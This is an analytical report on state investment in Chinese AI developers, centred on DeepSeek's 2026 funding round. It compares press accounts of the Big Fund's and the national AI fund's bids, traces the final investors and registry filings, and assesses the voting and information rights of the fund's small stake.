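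Among younger developers, StepFun has some of the best-documented state investors. The former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin founded the company in 2023, and on 26 January 2026 it announced that it had raised more than 5 billion yuan. According to Chen (陳), in *中國版「xAI+特斯拉」來了？*, the investors included a Shanghai city fund, investment companies from the Pudong and Xuhui districts of Shanghai, a fund from Wuxi, the Xiamen trading company ITG and an arm of the insurer China Life. Tencent and other existing shareholders also invested more. The announcement did not break the total down by investor, so the state's share cannot be calculated from it.

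These are mostly local investors. A district government that buys shares in an AI company may hope for offices, jobs and tax revenue as well as a return, while the national AI fund is supposed to invest with the whole country's AI industry in mind. The difference could matter to a founder, because a single central shareholder can speak with more authority than several small local ones, which are unlikely to act together.

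Central state money had also reached model developers through the China Internet Investment Fund, which the cyberspace regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017. In July 2018 the fund led a 600-million-yuan round in Unisound, a speech-recognition company that now develops large models and listed in Hong Kong in June 2025. Unisound was not yet a language-model developer in 2018, so the investment is weak evidence of the state's interest in such companies. The fund's stake in ModelBest, another developer on Sina's list, is more relevant, but Sina does not give the date or the amount invested.

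| Developer | State investor | Date | Sum or stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisound | China Internet Investment Fund | July 2018 | Led a 600-million-yuan round |
| iFlytek | China Mobile | By the end of 2023 | 10.01% |
| StepFun | Shanghai, Pudong, Xuhui, Wuxi and Xiamen investors; China Life | January 2026 | Part of more than 5 billion yuan |
| iFlytek | National AI fund | April 2026 | 850 million yuan |
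| iFlytek | Military-civil fund, second phase | April 2026 | 700 million yuan |

The evidence on Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is weaker. Lazarus's *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Fortune, 2026) described Moonshot's $700 million round of January 2026 as state-backed but named no state investor. The article also wrongly treated the Big Fund's investment in DeepSeek as complete, so its description of Moonshot deserves some caution. By October Sina was listing the national AI fund as the lead investor in a later Moonshot round.

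In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a note from the data company PitchBook, Tng and George (2026) list the sums several other developers raised but don't name the investors. MiniMax raised $654 million in March 2024, and Baichuan raised $688.5 million that July. Zhipu and MiniMax then raised $559 million and $619 million in their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. The missing names aren't evidence that the state stayed out, because the note doesn't name StepFun's investors either.

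State money can also reach model developers through private venture capital firms, which invest limited partners' money under their own names. In 2024, 82% of the new money that limited partners put into Chinese funds came from state-owned capital, according to ChinaTalk. When a private firm buys shares in a model developer, a local government may therefore have paid for much of the purchase, so nobody can work out the state's full share of these companies from the names of their direct shareholders.

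In late April 2026 China's main economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without government clearance, Lazarus reported. The US government had already restricted such investments in January 2025. The two measures left model developers with fewer sources of large investments, which probably made state funds more welcome.

### PitchBook's count of government-linked deals

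Tng and George counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Total AI deals rose only from 932 in 2017 to 1,013 in 2025, so the government-linked share grew from about 1% to roughly 14%.

The 14% figure is probably an upper limit. Tng and George also give 1,205 deals with venture capital firms for 2025, more than the total number of AI deals that year, so the breakdown by investor must use a different counting method, perhaps one that can count a deal more than once. Whatever the method, venture capital firms remained far more common than government-linked investors, at least under their own names.

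The figures cover much more than language models. PitchBook's list of the largest AI deals since 2023 includes an electric-car maker and a maker of augmented-reality glasses. Tng and George found government-backed investors especially active in semiconductors, as one would expect from the Big Fund's history. If state investors bought into more AI chip companies, the count would rise even if none of them had bought a share in a model developer.

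PitchBook also lists a $700 million investment in DeepSeek that closed on 14 August 2025, but the entry looks like a mistake. It would mean that the 2026 round was not DeepSeek's first, yet company records from April 2026 still showed the company held by Liang and people close to him, and every account of the 2026 talks describes them as the first with outside investors. One such mistake wouldn't change a rise from under 10 to over 140, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single deal in the data.

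The rise fits the findings of *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which describes national and local governments in China as acting like venture capitalists. By the time of the DeepSeek talks, state funds commonly bought shares in AI companies. Leading the first round of the country's best-known model developer would have been a larger step, mainly because of the company's size and the fund's role.

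### Whether DeepSeek would have been the Big Fund's first model developer

The Financial Times wrote only that the Big Fund had not publicly backed any of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. Whether DeepSeek would have been the Big Fund's first stake in a language-model developer depends on how one counts the national AI fund's investments.

If only direct holdings count, the claim is probably right, because the Big Fund itself is not among the state investors in the table. A small direct holding could escape notice among the fund's thousands of indirect ones, but a stake in a well-known developer would have been hard to keep quiet.

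The claim is wrong if indirect holdings are included. The national AI fund, which gets 99.9% of its capital from Big Fund III, paid for its iFlytek shares by 15 April 2026, three weeks before the Financial Times article. The purchase was also public, since the underwriters' report named the fund and gave the exact sum.

iFlytek is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because it trains large language models and was raising money partly to train more. The Financial Times's narrower claim about DeepSeek's rivals is defensible, since iFlytek sells learning tablets and other products and has a much longer history than the start-ups usually compared with DeepSeek.

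DeepSeek could have been the Big Fund's first investment in a model developer only if the Big Fund had planned to buy the shares itself. Reuters reported that the bidder was the national AI fund, which Guozhi Investment manages. If so, the Big Fund would not have chosen DeepSeek, just as it did not choose iFlytek. If the national AI fund's investments are counted as the Big Fund's, iFlytek came first.

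## What each news organisation reported in May 2026

Public information about the state funds' bid comes from half a dozen news reports, most of them published between 6 and 8 May. The reports relied on anonymous sources, and one important claim came from a single source.

### The reports of 6 to 8 May

The Financial Times published first. Four people with knowledge of the discussions told the newspaper that the Big Fund was "seeking to lead" the investment at a valuation of about $45 billion. Two of them said Liang might also invest his own money. The newspaper said the final line-up of investors was still open. It did not say how much DeepSeek aimed to raise, and it did not mention the national AI fund.

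Reuters followed later the same day, crediting the Financial Times with the first report. It wrote that the national AI fund was in talks to be "a lead investor", which is slightly weaker than the Financial Times's wording because it allows for another lead investor. In the fullest version of the Reuters text, The Standard's *DeepSeek could be valued at up to US$50 billion in first fundraising*, three people gave the valuation of up to $50 billion, but only one of them named the fund. Separate sources gave the $3 billion to $4 billion target.

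Bloomberg also carried the story on 6 May, but Bloomberg Law's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) attributes the talks entirely to the Financial Times. It therefore relies on the same four people as the Financial Times report and is not a second confirmation.

The Wall Street Journal named the national AI fund, as Reuters had. According to a summary by the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, the Journal reported that the fund had made progress in talks to invest and that some potential investors valued DeepSeek at around $50 billion. The summary does not mention the fund leading the round.

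On 8 May the South China Morning Post reported that the round would close soon. Three people told the newspaper that a group of state-linked investors, including "AI-focused affiliates" under Big Fund III, was backing it, according to an excerpt in climateerinvest's *DeepSeek to soon close first external fundraising in US$50b valuation* (2026). The three also warned that the valuation could still change.

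The same day, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks, that Liang planned to make the largest investment himself and that DeepSeek now hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), about twice the sum Reuters had reported two days earlier. The article appears on the publication's topic page for the national AI fund, so its reporters probably connected that fund with the round too, though the listing doesn't show what role they expected the fund to play.

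| Report | Date | Sources | Investor named | Role | Size of round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 6 May | Four people | Big Fund | Seeking to lead | – | About $45 billion |
| Reuters, in The Standard | 6 May | One for the fund, three for the valuation, others for the size | National AI fund | "A lead investor" | $3–4 billion | Up to $50 billion |
| Bloomberg Law | 6 May | The Financial Times | Big Fund | In talks to lead | – | About $45 billion |
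| Wall Street Journal, in NeoFeed | May | Unnumbered | National AI fund | Investor | – | About $50 billion |
| South China Morning Post, in climateerinvest | 8 May | Three people | AI-focused affiliates of Big Fund III | Among the backers | – | Up to $50 billion |
| The Information | 8 May | Two people | Liang | Largest investor | Up to $7.35 billion | – |

The claim that a state fund might lead the round comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times and one who spoke to Reuters. The Reuters source may be one of the same four people.

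### Valuation and size

DeepSeek's reported valuation more than quadrupled in under three weeks. The Information had put it above $10 billion on 17 April and above $20 billion on 22 April, citing four people for the second figure.

The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* attributed part of the rise in DeepSeek's valuation to the Big Fund's involvement, on the theory that other investors will pay more for a company the state has endorsed. The timing makes that doubtful. According to gentic.news' AI-written summary, *DeepSeek Seeks $300M+ at $10B+ Valuation to Retain AI Talent* (2026), the South China Morning Post had reported in April that affiliates of Big Fund III would probably take part. If the summary is accurate, investors already expected state money when the valuation was $10 billion, and some were already speculating that it could pass $100 billion. News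 that a state fund wanted to lead could still have raised the valuation further, but there was plenty of demand without it.

The gap between $45 billion and $50 billion is small and may come from different ways of counting. Neither the Financial Times nor Reuters specified whether its figure was pre-money or post-money. If $45 billion was the value before the investment, adding the $3 billion to $4 billion that Reuters reported gives a post-money value of $48 billion to $49 billion, close to the top of the Reuters range. Alternatively, the sources may have heard different numbers, as the price was changing every few days during the negotiation.

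The two figures for the size of the round are further apart, but Liang's own money could account for much of the difference. His eventual contribution left roughly 30 billion yuan for other investors. That is about $4.4 billion at The Information's exchange rate, slightly above the Reuters range. Reuters's sources may have counted only outside investment, while The Information's sources counted the whole round. Or DeepSeek may have raised its target during that week.

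Even if Liang had invested more than any of the others, a state fund could still have been the lead investor among the outsiders. But he would have needed less of their money, which would have weakened the fund's bargaining position.

### Whether the two funds were the same bidder

The Financial Times and Reuters were probably describing the same proposed investment. Big Fund III supplies almost all the national AI fund's capital, so someone in the talks could loosely have called an investment from the AI fund "Big Fund money". The Big Fund was also much better known than the AI fund, which was only 16 months old.

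The South China Morning Post's wording supports this reading. "AI-focused affiliates" under Big Fund III nearly describes the national AI fund, and it connects the name the Financial Times used with the one Reuters used. The plural could include another vehicle, although none of the reports named one. The outcome also fits, since the national AI fund bought shares in June, according to the AFP report in The Standard, *DeepSeek valued at more than 50 bn after funding round*.

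The main reason to doubt Reuters's version is that it had one source, while the Financial Times had four for its own. That difference is weaker evidence than usual, because four people who all used the familiar name loosely would produce the same error as one. Reuters's source drew a distinction that the other four may not have considered, and Reuters kept to it after seeing the Financial Times's story.

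The Financial Times also gave an explanation for the bid that would fit a chip fund. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model, released in April, to run on Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips, and the newspaper wrote that Beijing wanted chipmakers and model developers to work closely together. That would be a sensible motive for either the Big Fund or an AI fund financed by a chip fund, so it doesn't help much to establish which one was bidding.

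A single bid under two names would explain the reports with the fewest assumptions. If the two funds had been bidding separately, at least one report would probably have named both as bidders. The Big Fund may instead have begun the talks and later handed the investment to the national AI fund. If so, the handover had probably started by 6 May, when Reuters named the AI fund as the prospective investor.

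### What the shared money leaves open

Even if both names referred to the same money, it mattered which fund invested. The Big Fund would have invested directly through its own board and managers, who had spent more than a decade on chip companies, while the national AI fund would have invested through its manager, Guozhi Investment. The owner of almost all the money and the manager choosing the investment could have wanted different things from DeepSeek, such as more use of Chinese chips or a higher return.

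The choice of fund also affected how much of its capital the investment would have used. A purchase of 10 billion yuan, for example, would have used about 17% of the national AI fund's registered capital but only about 3% of Big Fund III's. Ten billion yuan is about the size of a single factory investment by the Big Fund.

If DeepSeek had granted its lead investor a board seat or a veto, the fund on the shareholder register would normally have exercised that right. As a limited partner, Big Fund III could not automatically have used the national AI fund's rights. It might have had influence in practice, but none of the May reports described how the two funds would divide decisions about using them.

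Buying the shares through the national AI fund would also have split responsibility for a bad result. If DeepSeek had failed, Big Fund III would have borne 99.9% of the loss on an investment that Guozhi had chosen. The industry and finance ministries, which guide the fund, might have had to explain it as well. If the Big Fund had bought the shares directly, its managers would have been answerable for both the choice and the loss.

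The Next Web wrote that a direct investment in DeepSeek would be by far the largest extension of the Big Fund's mandate. That is reasonable if the Big Fund was the buyer. If the buyer was the national AI fund, the investment fell within that fund's existing mandate, and the larger change had happened when Big Fund III agreed to finance the AI fund.

### The investors DeepSeek preferred

The reports from early May mostly concern what the funds wanted, but the South China Morning Post also covered what DeepSeek wanted. Its sources had said earlier that the company was giving priority to state-backed and industrial investors, including local government guidance funds and platforms connected to them. DeepSeek favoured investors that could provide resources such as AI infrastructure over those that could offer only money, according to the excerpt in climateerinvest.

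Computing power was hard for DeepSeek to buy at any price. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia's most advanced chips could not legally enter China, and that China's own chip production was a fraction of America's and at least two generations behind. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, added that the industry had moved on from chatbots to agents, which carry out longer tasks with less human help and need far more computing power. An investor with access to a data centre could therefore offer DeepSeek computing power that an ordinary venture capital firm could not.

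It is less obvious what the national AI fund could have offered. A city government might have a computing centre with spare capacity, but the national AI fund is a pool of money. It could have used its connection to the Big Fund to introduce DeepSeek to chip companies such as SMIC, but it could not have told those companies what to do.

The Financial Times's April source had described state funds as the second choice, after cloud and computing companies. The South China Morning Post's sources grouped state-backed and industrial investors together and said both were valued for their resources. Both accounts suggest that DeepSeek was willing to have the state as a shareholder, despite Liang's earlier caution, but not that it wanted a state fund to set the terms.

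Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek nears first fundraising round as Chinese state capital joins AI race*, an article for the state-run China News Service, gives a possible order of events, citing an investor familiar with DeepSeek's management. The investor said that people had first expected state-backed capital to dominate the round, and that the company opened it to private investors after the May Day holiday at the start of the month. Tencent and Alibaba were already in talks in April, so "private investors" probably means investment firms such as Monolith and Hillhouse, which Zhang mentions.

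If this investor was right, the Financial Times and Reuters published their reports at about the time the state funds' position began to weaken. A fund that expected to be the main outside investor could reasonably have hoped to lead the round, but it had less reason to once Liang was planning to invest the most and more private investors were competing for the remaining shares. This is one person's account, though, and it doesn't show whether DeepSeek ever offered a state fund the lead.

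### Who commented

None of the parties confirmed the talks. The Big Fund and Tencent declined to comment to Reuters and did not immediately respond to the Financial Times. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to either newsroom. Reuters could not reach Liang, who its sources said was directly involved in the negotiations. DeepSeek, Big Fund III and Tencent also did not immediately respond to the South China Morning Post.

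None of the three organisations listed Guozhi Investment among those it had contacted. Reuters named the national AI fund as the bidder, but reported only that the Big Fund had declined to comment. The Big Fund did not use that chance to correct the Financial Times, which is weak evidence that the newspaper was right, because a fund that never discusses unfinished deals would also have declined.

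Only Hillhouse gave a substantive reply. The South China Morning Post's sources had said the firm was involved in the discussions, and a spokesman answered that it was not investing in DeepSeek. Both could be true, since many firms that discuss a deal never sign one. Three weeks later, Zhang still listed Hillhouse among the firms in talks.

The first reports that the round had closed were also unconfirmed. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) cautioned that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed the news, and AFP asked the companies for comment but received none.

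### Coverage that treated the talks as a deal

Some news organisations dropped these qualifications within hours. The Next Web's headline described the Big Fund as "now leading" the round, though the article noted that the round had not closed and that none of the companies had commented. Quartz (2026) began correctly with the national AI fund, then wrote that Reuters had reported the Big Fund as a potential lead investor. Reuters had only repeated that claim from the Financial Times and attributed it accordingly. A reader of Quartz could easily have concluded that Reuters and the Financial Times had independently identified the Big Fund.

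Fortune made the most serious mistake on 19 May, when it treated the investment as complete and named the Big Fund as the lead investor. On 22 May, The Information was still reporting that the battery maker CATL planned to invest. The round closed in mid-June, with the national AI fund supplying about 2% of the total.

The article seems to have combined several reports. It names the same lead investor as the Financial Times, its valuation of $45 billion to $50 billion covers the figures from both the Financial Times and Reuters, and its maximum of $7.35 billion matches The Information's figure. But Lazarus left out that The Information had also reported that Liang would invest the most. Including this would have made the round much harder to present as mainly a government investment.

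Zhang reported on 29 May that the chip fund was still expected to lead the round and that DeepSeek had "largely finalized" its list of investors. Zhang worked for a state news agency but attributed the claim to media reports, so the article was not an official confirmation. It also quoted Song Xiangqing, vice-chairman of the Commerce Economy Association of China, who said that leading the round would be the fund's first investment in a "pure" language-model company. The word "pure" excludes iFlytek, which could otherwise contradict his statement.

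After the round closed, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, by Jiang and Chen in the South China Morning Post, described the expectation that the Big Fund would lead as "earlier speculation". The phrase is a little unfair to the Financial Times, which had cited four people with knowledge of the talks. It had reported only that the fund was seeking to lead, which could be true even if the bid later failed.

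## From a proposed lead role to 980 million yuan: the deal of June 2026

The bid to lead the round failed. The national AI fund had at some point planned to lead it, but invested about $150 million, far less than it had first planned, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Their account of the AI fund's plan supports Reuters's account of who was bidding.

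The AI fund's role shrank in stages. In early May it hoped to lead the round. Later that month Bloomberg reported that it was discussing an investment of about 10 billion yuan, which would have made it one of the largest outside investors even if it didn't lead. By 3 June some investors had begun signing term sheets, which set a deal's main terms before the full contracts. Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek close to sealing US$7 bil funding in historic AI deal* named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the two biggest of these investors and mentioned the AI fund only as a participant. When the round closed about two weeks later, the fund invested about 980 million yuan, about a tenth of the amount discussed in May.

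### The investors and their sums

*510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (Ye 叶, 2026), an article in National Business Daily, gives the fullest list of investors. Ye took the sums from earlier press reports, and the companies she asked did not confirm them. However, they closely match company records from a month later, which gave the shares that most investors held in the partnership through which they had invested. STAR Market Daily published those shares in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026).

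| Investor | Business | Reported sum (billion yuan) | Share of the partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 | – |
| Tencent | Social media and games | 10 | Over 33% |
| CATL and the affiliated Puquan Capital | Batteries | 5 | About 17% |
| NetEase | Games | 3 | About 10% |
| JD.com | Online retail | 3 | About 10% |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital | 3 | About 10% |
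| Monolith | Venture capital | 3 | 9.7% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | Investment firm | 1.5 | 5% |
| Shixiang | Investment firm | 1.5 | 5% |
| National AI fund | State fund | 0.98 | Invested directly |

The sums add up to about 51 billion yuan, of which Liang supplied 39%. The AI fund made the smallest investment on the list.

Several of the larger investors could offer DeepSeek more than money. A computing executive in Hangzhou told Ye that DeepSeek had probably accepted CATL as an investor because DeepSeek's data centres would eventually need solar power and batteries. DeepSeek had been advertising since late April for staff to build and run a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. A state-sector investor said that Tencent, JD.com and NetEase hoped to combine DeepSeek's models with their own AI plans. Alibaba, which has its own leading models, joined the early talks but did not invest, according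 to Bloomberg.

### The registry entry and the July filings

On 18 June Ye searched the government's company register and found no new shareholders. The register changed on 14 July, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) article *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million to nearly 16.45 million yuan. The two new shareholders were Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership holding the other outside investors' money, with 8.52%, and the national AI fund, listed under its full legal name, with 0.28%.

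This entry is better evidence than anything published in May or June because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources. In June, TMTPost wrote that it was unclear how state money had entered the deal, since the Financial Times had named the Big Fund and The Information had named the AI fund. The register lists the AI fund as a direct shareholder and does not list the Big Fund.

The price became public two days later through a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker. Korrun had invested in a fund managed by Monolith, and stock-exchange rules required it to report the investment. The fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). That implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or about $52 billion (the headline's figure is in Singapore dollars).

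Other July reports gave a range of 320 to 350 billion yuan. The lower end probably comes from rounding. By-Health, a maker of food supplements, had invested 130 million yuan through the same Monolith fund and reported an indirect stake of 0.04%. A stake of exactly 0.04% would imply a valuation of 325 billion yuan. At Korrun's price, the same money would have bought 0.037%, which also rounds to 0.04%, so the two filings are consistent with a single price.

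The 400 billion yuan valuation that a source gave the South China Morning Post in June now looks too high. At that valuation, 980 million yuan would have bought less than 0.25% of DeepSeek, but the fund holds 0.28% according to the register. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also put the post-money valuation at just over 350 billion yuan.

It is unclear from the register where Liang's 20 billion yuan went. His direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01%, and that of Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership he controls, fell from 66% to 60.19%, according to Ye (叶, 2026), in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*. Both stakes fell exactly as much as they would have if neither holder had received new shares. All the new registered capital went to Hangzhou Chengli and the AI fund, and the outside investors' shares of Chengli already add up to nearly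 100% without Liang.

The valuation nevertheless seems to include Liang's money. The outsiders' combined 8.8% was worth about 30.9 billion yuan at Korrun's price. Adding Liang's 20 billion gives 50.9 billion, close to the reported size of the round. Subtracting that total from the 350.88 billion valuation leaves almost exactly 300 billion, a likely figure for negotiators to have chosen as the pre-money valuation. Liang may have been paying for shares he had already registered in April, when he took up that month's entire capital increase, but this is only an inference from the figures.

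A pre-money valuation of 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion, also makes it more likely that the $45 billion valuation the Financial Times reported in May was pre-money and the $50 billion Reuters reported was post-money. If so, the valuation hardly changed between early May and the closing.

### What the money bought

The table compares the sum under discussion in May with the final sum. The second column assumes that the round stayed the same size because other outside investors put in less.

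| | 980 million yuan | 10 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 51-billion-yuan round | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| Share of the outside money (about 31 billion) | About 3% | 32% |
| Share of DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan | 0.28% | 2.85% |
| Share of the fund's registered capital | 1.6% | 16.7% |

With 10 billion yuan, the fund would have matched Tencent as the largest outside investor. The stake would also have been large enough to affect the fund's overall returns. If DeepSeek's shares doubled in value, it would gain 10 billion yuan, a sixth of the fund's capital, while the actual stake would gain less than 1 billion.

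State money also entered the round through Monolith's fund, in addition to the AI fund's 980 million yuan. Ye found several state-backed investors in Monolith's fund, including a Zhejiang provincial fund with 6.9% and a Beijing fund with 5.5%. Vehicles linked to a Shanghai newspaper group, Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district and a state-controlled company in Suzhou together held another 8.6%. None of these five investors appears on DeepSeek's list of shareholders. If the percentages are shares of the 2.9 billion yuan that Monolith's fund invested, the five put in about 610 million, nearly two-thirds as much as the AI fund.

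### How the outside money entered

Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for the round, was set up in mid-May. Its general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company of which Liang owns 99%, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). The outside investors joined Chengli as limited partners, so Liang casts the votes on the DeepSeek shares Chengli bought with their money.

Korrun's 40 million yuan passed through more layers than most investors' money. A Korrun subsidiary owns about 1.4% of Monolith's fund, which owns 9.7% of Chengli, which owns 8.52% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the three gives the 0.0114% of DeepSeek that Korrun reported. Korrun has a claim on that fraction of DeepSeek's value, but it could influence DeepSeek only through Monolith and then Liang.

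The limited partners also accepted a five-year lock-up and do not expect board seats, according to *傳DeepSeek完成逾2200億融資 特殊交易結構引熱議*, in which the Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網) relays The Information's account. In return, they receive preferential access to financial information and priority to invest in later rounds. Liang's team also insisted on checking which people and companies were behind each investing fund, so that shares could not end up with unknown owners.

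The national AI fund was the only exception. The Information reported that the fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was free of the lock-up, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). Reuters could not verify this at the time.

The evidence for the three parts of the exception is uneven. The register confirms the direct holding. Such a holding normally carries a vote, and Bloomberg separately reported, in a headline collected in Techmeme's *Sources*, that the fund had gained voting rights while Tencent and JD.com had none. The evidence for the lock-up exemption comes mainly from The Information, because a company register doesn't record private promises not to sell.

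That exemption may also be of limited use. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and under Chinese law the existing shareholders of such a company can match an outsider's offer for shares unless its charter provides otherwise. Liang could keep out an unwelcome buyer by paying the same price. If DeepSeek lists on a mainland exchange, the law will also bar everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for a year after it. Still, the fund can look for a buyer now, while Tencent will have to wait until 2031.

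### What a vote of 0.28% can do

*DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*, in World Journal (世界新聞網), reports that Liang controlled all the votes in DeepSeek before the round. He now controls 99.72% of them, with 31.01% in his own name, 60.19% through Ningbo Cheng'en and 8.52% through Hangzhou Chengli. The AI fund has the other 0.28%.

*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a ciw.news newsletter commentary, puts Liang's control after the round at roughly 84%. That was his share of DeepSeek's value before he added to it in April, and it understates his share of the votes, which is 99.72%. He now probably holds about 82% of the value, assuming his part of Ningbo Cheng'en hasn't changed. His share of the votes is larger because of the two partnerships.

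Shareholders in a limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital unless the charter says otherwise. The company law, last revised in 2023, sets these thresholds for the main shareholder powers:

| Power | Holding needed | Does 0.28% suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a change to the charter, a capital increase, a merger or a dissolution | More than one-third of the votes | No |
| Block an ordinary resolution | Half of the votes | No |
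| Demand an extraordinary shareholders' meeting | One-tenth of the votes | No |
| Ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company | One-tenth of the votes | No |
| Inspect the accounting books | Any shareholding | Yes |
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Any shareholding | Yes |
| Buy a proportional part of a new share issue | Any shareholding | Yes, unless all shareholders have agreed otherwise |

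The answers would be the same for a stake of 2.85%. At the June price, the fund would have needed about 35 billion yuan to reach one-tenth of the votes, more than the total invested by all the outsiders. So the cut from 10 billion to 980 million yuan greatly reduced the fund's financial interest but took away no legal power it would otherwise have had.

Access to the accounts is probably the most useful of the remaining rights. A shareholder must ask in writing and give a purpose. The company can refuse if it has good grounds to think the purpose is improper, and the shareholder can then go to court. The 2023 revision extended the right to accounting vouchers, the invoices and receipts behind the entries in the books. The limited partners get whatever information Liang agreed to give them, but the AI fund has a legal right to ask for more.

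This right might end if DeepSeek listed on a stock market. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, where only shareholders who have held at least 3% for 180 days can demand to see the accounting books. Even an investment of 10 billion yuan would have given the fund slightly less than 3%.

A shareholder who votes against a merger or the sale of the company's main assets can ask the company to buy its shares at a reasonable price, even when the proposal is certain to pass. The AI fund could exit this way, but Tencent could not, because Chengli is the shareholder and Liang decides how Chengli votes.

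None of this lets the fund change DeepSeek's strategy. Officials have stronger tools for that than a 0.28% vote, such as regulation, government contracts and control over who may invest from abroad.

### Whether the stake is a golden share

A small state holding with a vote can be compared to a golden share, a stake with special powers out of proportion to its size. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to block unwanted takeovers of companies it had privatised. In the Chinese version, a state body typically buys about 1% of an internet company's operating subsidiary and receives a board seat, sometimes with a veto over matters such as content. In 2021, a state-owned company took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

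The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is smaller than that, but its size matters less than the rights attached to it. The majority can always outvote an ordinary shareholder with 1%, while a golden share of the same size lets its holder block certain decisions alone, or at least argue against them in the boardroom before the company makes them.

None of the main accounts of the June deal reports a veto or a board seat for the AI fund. ciw.news writes that Beijing got "the only outside seat", but the rights it then describes are the vote and the freedom from the lock-up. The July changes that newspapers found in the register concerned capital and shareholders, with no mention of a new director. This is weak evidence against a board seat and little evidence either way about a veto, which the parties could have put in a private shareholders' agreement. Based on what is known, the fund has an ordinary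 share on better terms than the other outsiders received, and calling that a golden share would be wrong.

### Why the fund invested so little

The Wall Street Journal's sources did not say who had cut the fund's investment or why. Several explanations are possible, but for most of them the sources support only the background facts, not a link to the cut.

Liang's wish to keep control is well documented. A source told Jiang and Chen that by leading the round himself he would continue to steer the company, and the partnership had the same purpose. His wish for control probably explains why no state fund led, because a lead investor would have negotiated over the terms Liang wanted to set. It is a weaker explanation for why the fund didn't invest 10 billion yuan as an ordinary participant, since 2.85% of the votes would not have threatened his control.

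Fairness to the other investors may have made a large state stake harder to accept. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for non-voting shares that it couldn't sell for five years. It might reasonably have objected if a state fund had bought as many shares without either restriction, and an exception for less than a billion yuan would have been easier to overlook. This is inference, and no source reports such an objection.

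The fund's own rules may have required the exception. A state-sector investor from the Yangtze delta told Ye that a state fund will fare better in later audits if it exercises its shareholder rights independently. (This investor called the AI fund the "national Big Fund", a loose usage that probably also explains the Financial Times's report.) STAR Market Daily learned in November that another state investor had stayed out of DeepSeek's second round because its rules barred it from entering such a structure. The state-backed investors in Monolith's fund were involved in Liang's partnership only indirectly, since they had bought into a professionally managed fund and Monolith had joined the partnership.

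Rules about direct holding explain the fund's terms but not the size of its investment. The two could still be connected. If the fund had to hold its shares directly and Liang wanted as few shares as possible outside his partnership, a small direct stake would have suited both. This explanation fits the most facts, but it is also inferred.

Price is a weaker explanation, because most of the increase in DeepSeek's valuation came before the fund's reported bid to lead. The valuation rose about fivefold between April and June, which might well have put off a fund that was supposed to invest early and small. But if the Financial Times's $45 billion was a pre-money figure, the price had barely changed after that bid when the fund cut its investment by nine-tenths.

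DeepSeek also had plenty of other investors to choose from. Ye describes strong demand from April onwards, including from an investor with Middle Eastern backing, and quotes a venture capitalist who said that wanting to invest did not mean Liang would take the money. If DeepSeek wanted only about 30 billion yuan from outsiders, another 9 billion from the AI fund would have displaced as much as NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital invested together. Two of those companies could also offer DeepSeek business. It is only an inference that this demand displaced the fund, but the timing fits the China News Service account of private investors entering the round in May.

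An investment of 10 billion yuan may have been far larger than the fund usually makes. It had paid 850 million yuan for its iFlytek shares in April, so its final investment in DeepSeek was close to its usual scale for a large deal. A small stake may also have been enough for the state's purposes. The investor from the Yangtze delta thought that having the fund as a shareholder mainly expressed the national will and would steady the company during China's AI competition with the United States.

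## State investors after the first round, July to December 2026

State-owned investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, almost thirty times what the national AI fund had invested in June. Nearly all of the money came from companies that had not taken part in the May bid. The AI fund invested about the same amount as it had in June.

### The pause in July

Talks on a second round began within weeks of the first round's close. DeepSeek wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Fan and Li reported on 25 July that the company had told some would-be investors it would not sign agreements in the coming days, although they had expected it to.

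Liang paused fundraising partly because he was frustrated by online reports of what he had supposedly told investors during the first round. In a purported transcript, which Bloomberg could not verify, he discussed China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. The pause did him no harm, though most founders would have suffered from suspending a round over a leak.

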